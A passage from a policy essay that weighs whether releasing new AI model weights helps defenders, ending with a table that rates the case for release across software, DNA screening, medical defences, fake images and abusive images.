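Defenders get very little in return. They already knew that people would misuse image generators in this way, and knowing it doesn't protect children. A detector can help a platform remove an image, or help the police work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing. But identifying an image as AI-made doesn't undo the harm to a real child whose face someone used, and the image is illegal in many countries whether or not AI made it. Samples and older weights could probably provide most of what a detector needs. Developers can at least keep this material out of the next generator's training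 data.

### The conditions by domain

The table applies the three conditions from software to each kind of harm. The last column shows how strong the case is for publishing new weights as a warning or a defensive tool.

| Domain | Can the same model help find and fix the weakness? | Can defenders copy the fix cheaply? | Do defenders control what needs fixing? | Case for release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
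| Well-maintained software | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Strong if adversaries already have the ability, otherwise uncertain |
| Outdated or neglected software | Yes | Only if someone writes a fix | Often not | Weak |
| DNA screening programs | Probably | Yes | Yes, at companies that screen | Untested, and restricted access may be enough |
| Vaccines and other medical defences | Partly | No | No | Weak |
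| Fake images from new generators | Partly | Yes | Only on their own platforms | Weak, because samples and older weights do much of the work |
| Fake images from fine-tuned copies | Perhaps | Yes | Only on their own platforms | Largely untested |
| Abusive images | Only for detection | Detectors, but nothing undoes the harm | No | Very weak |
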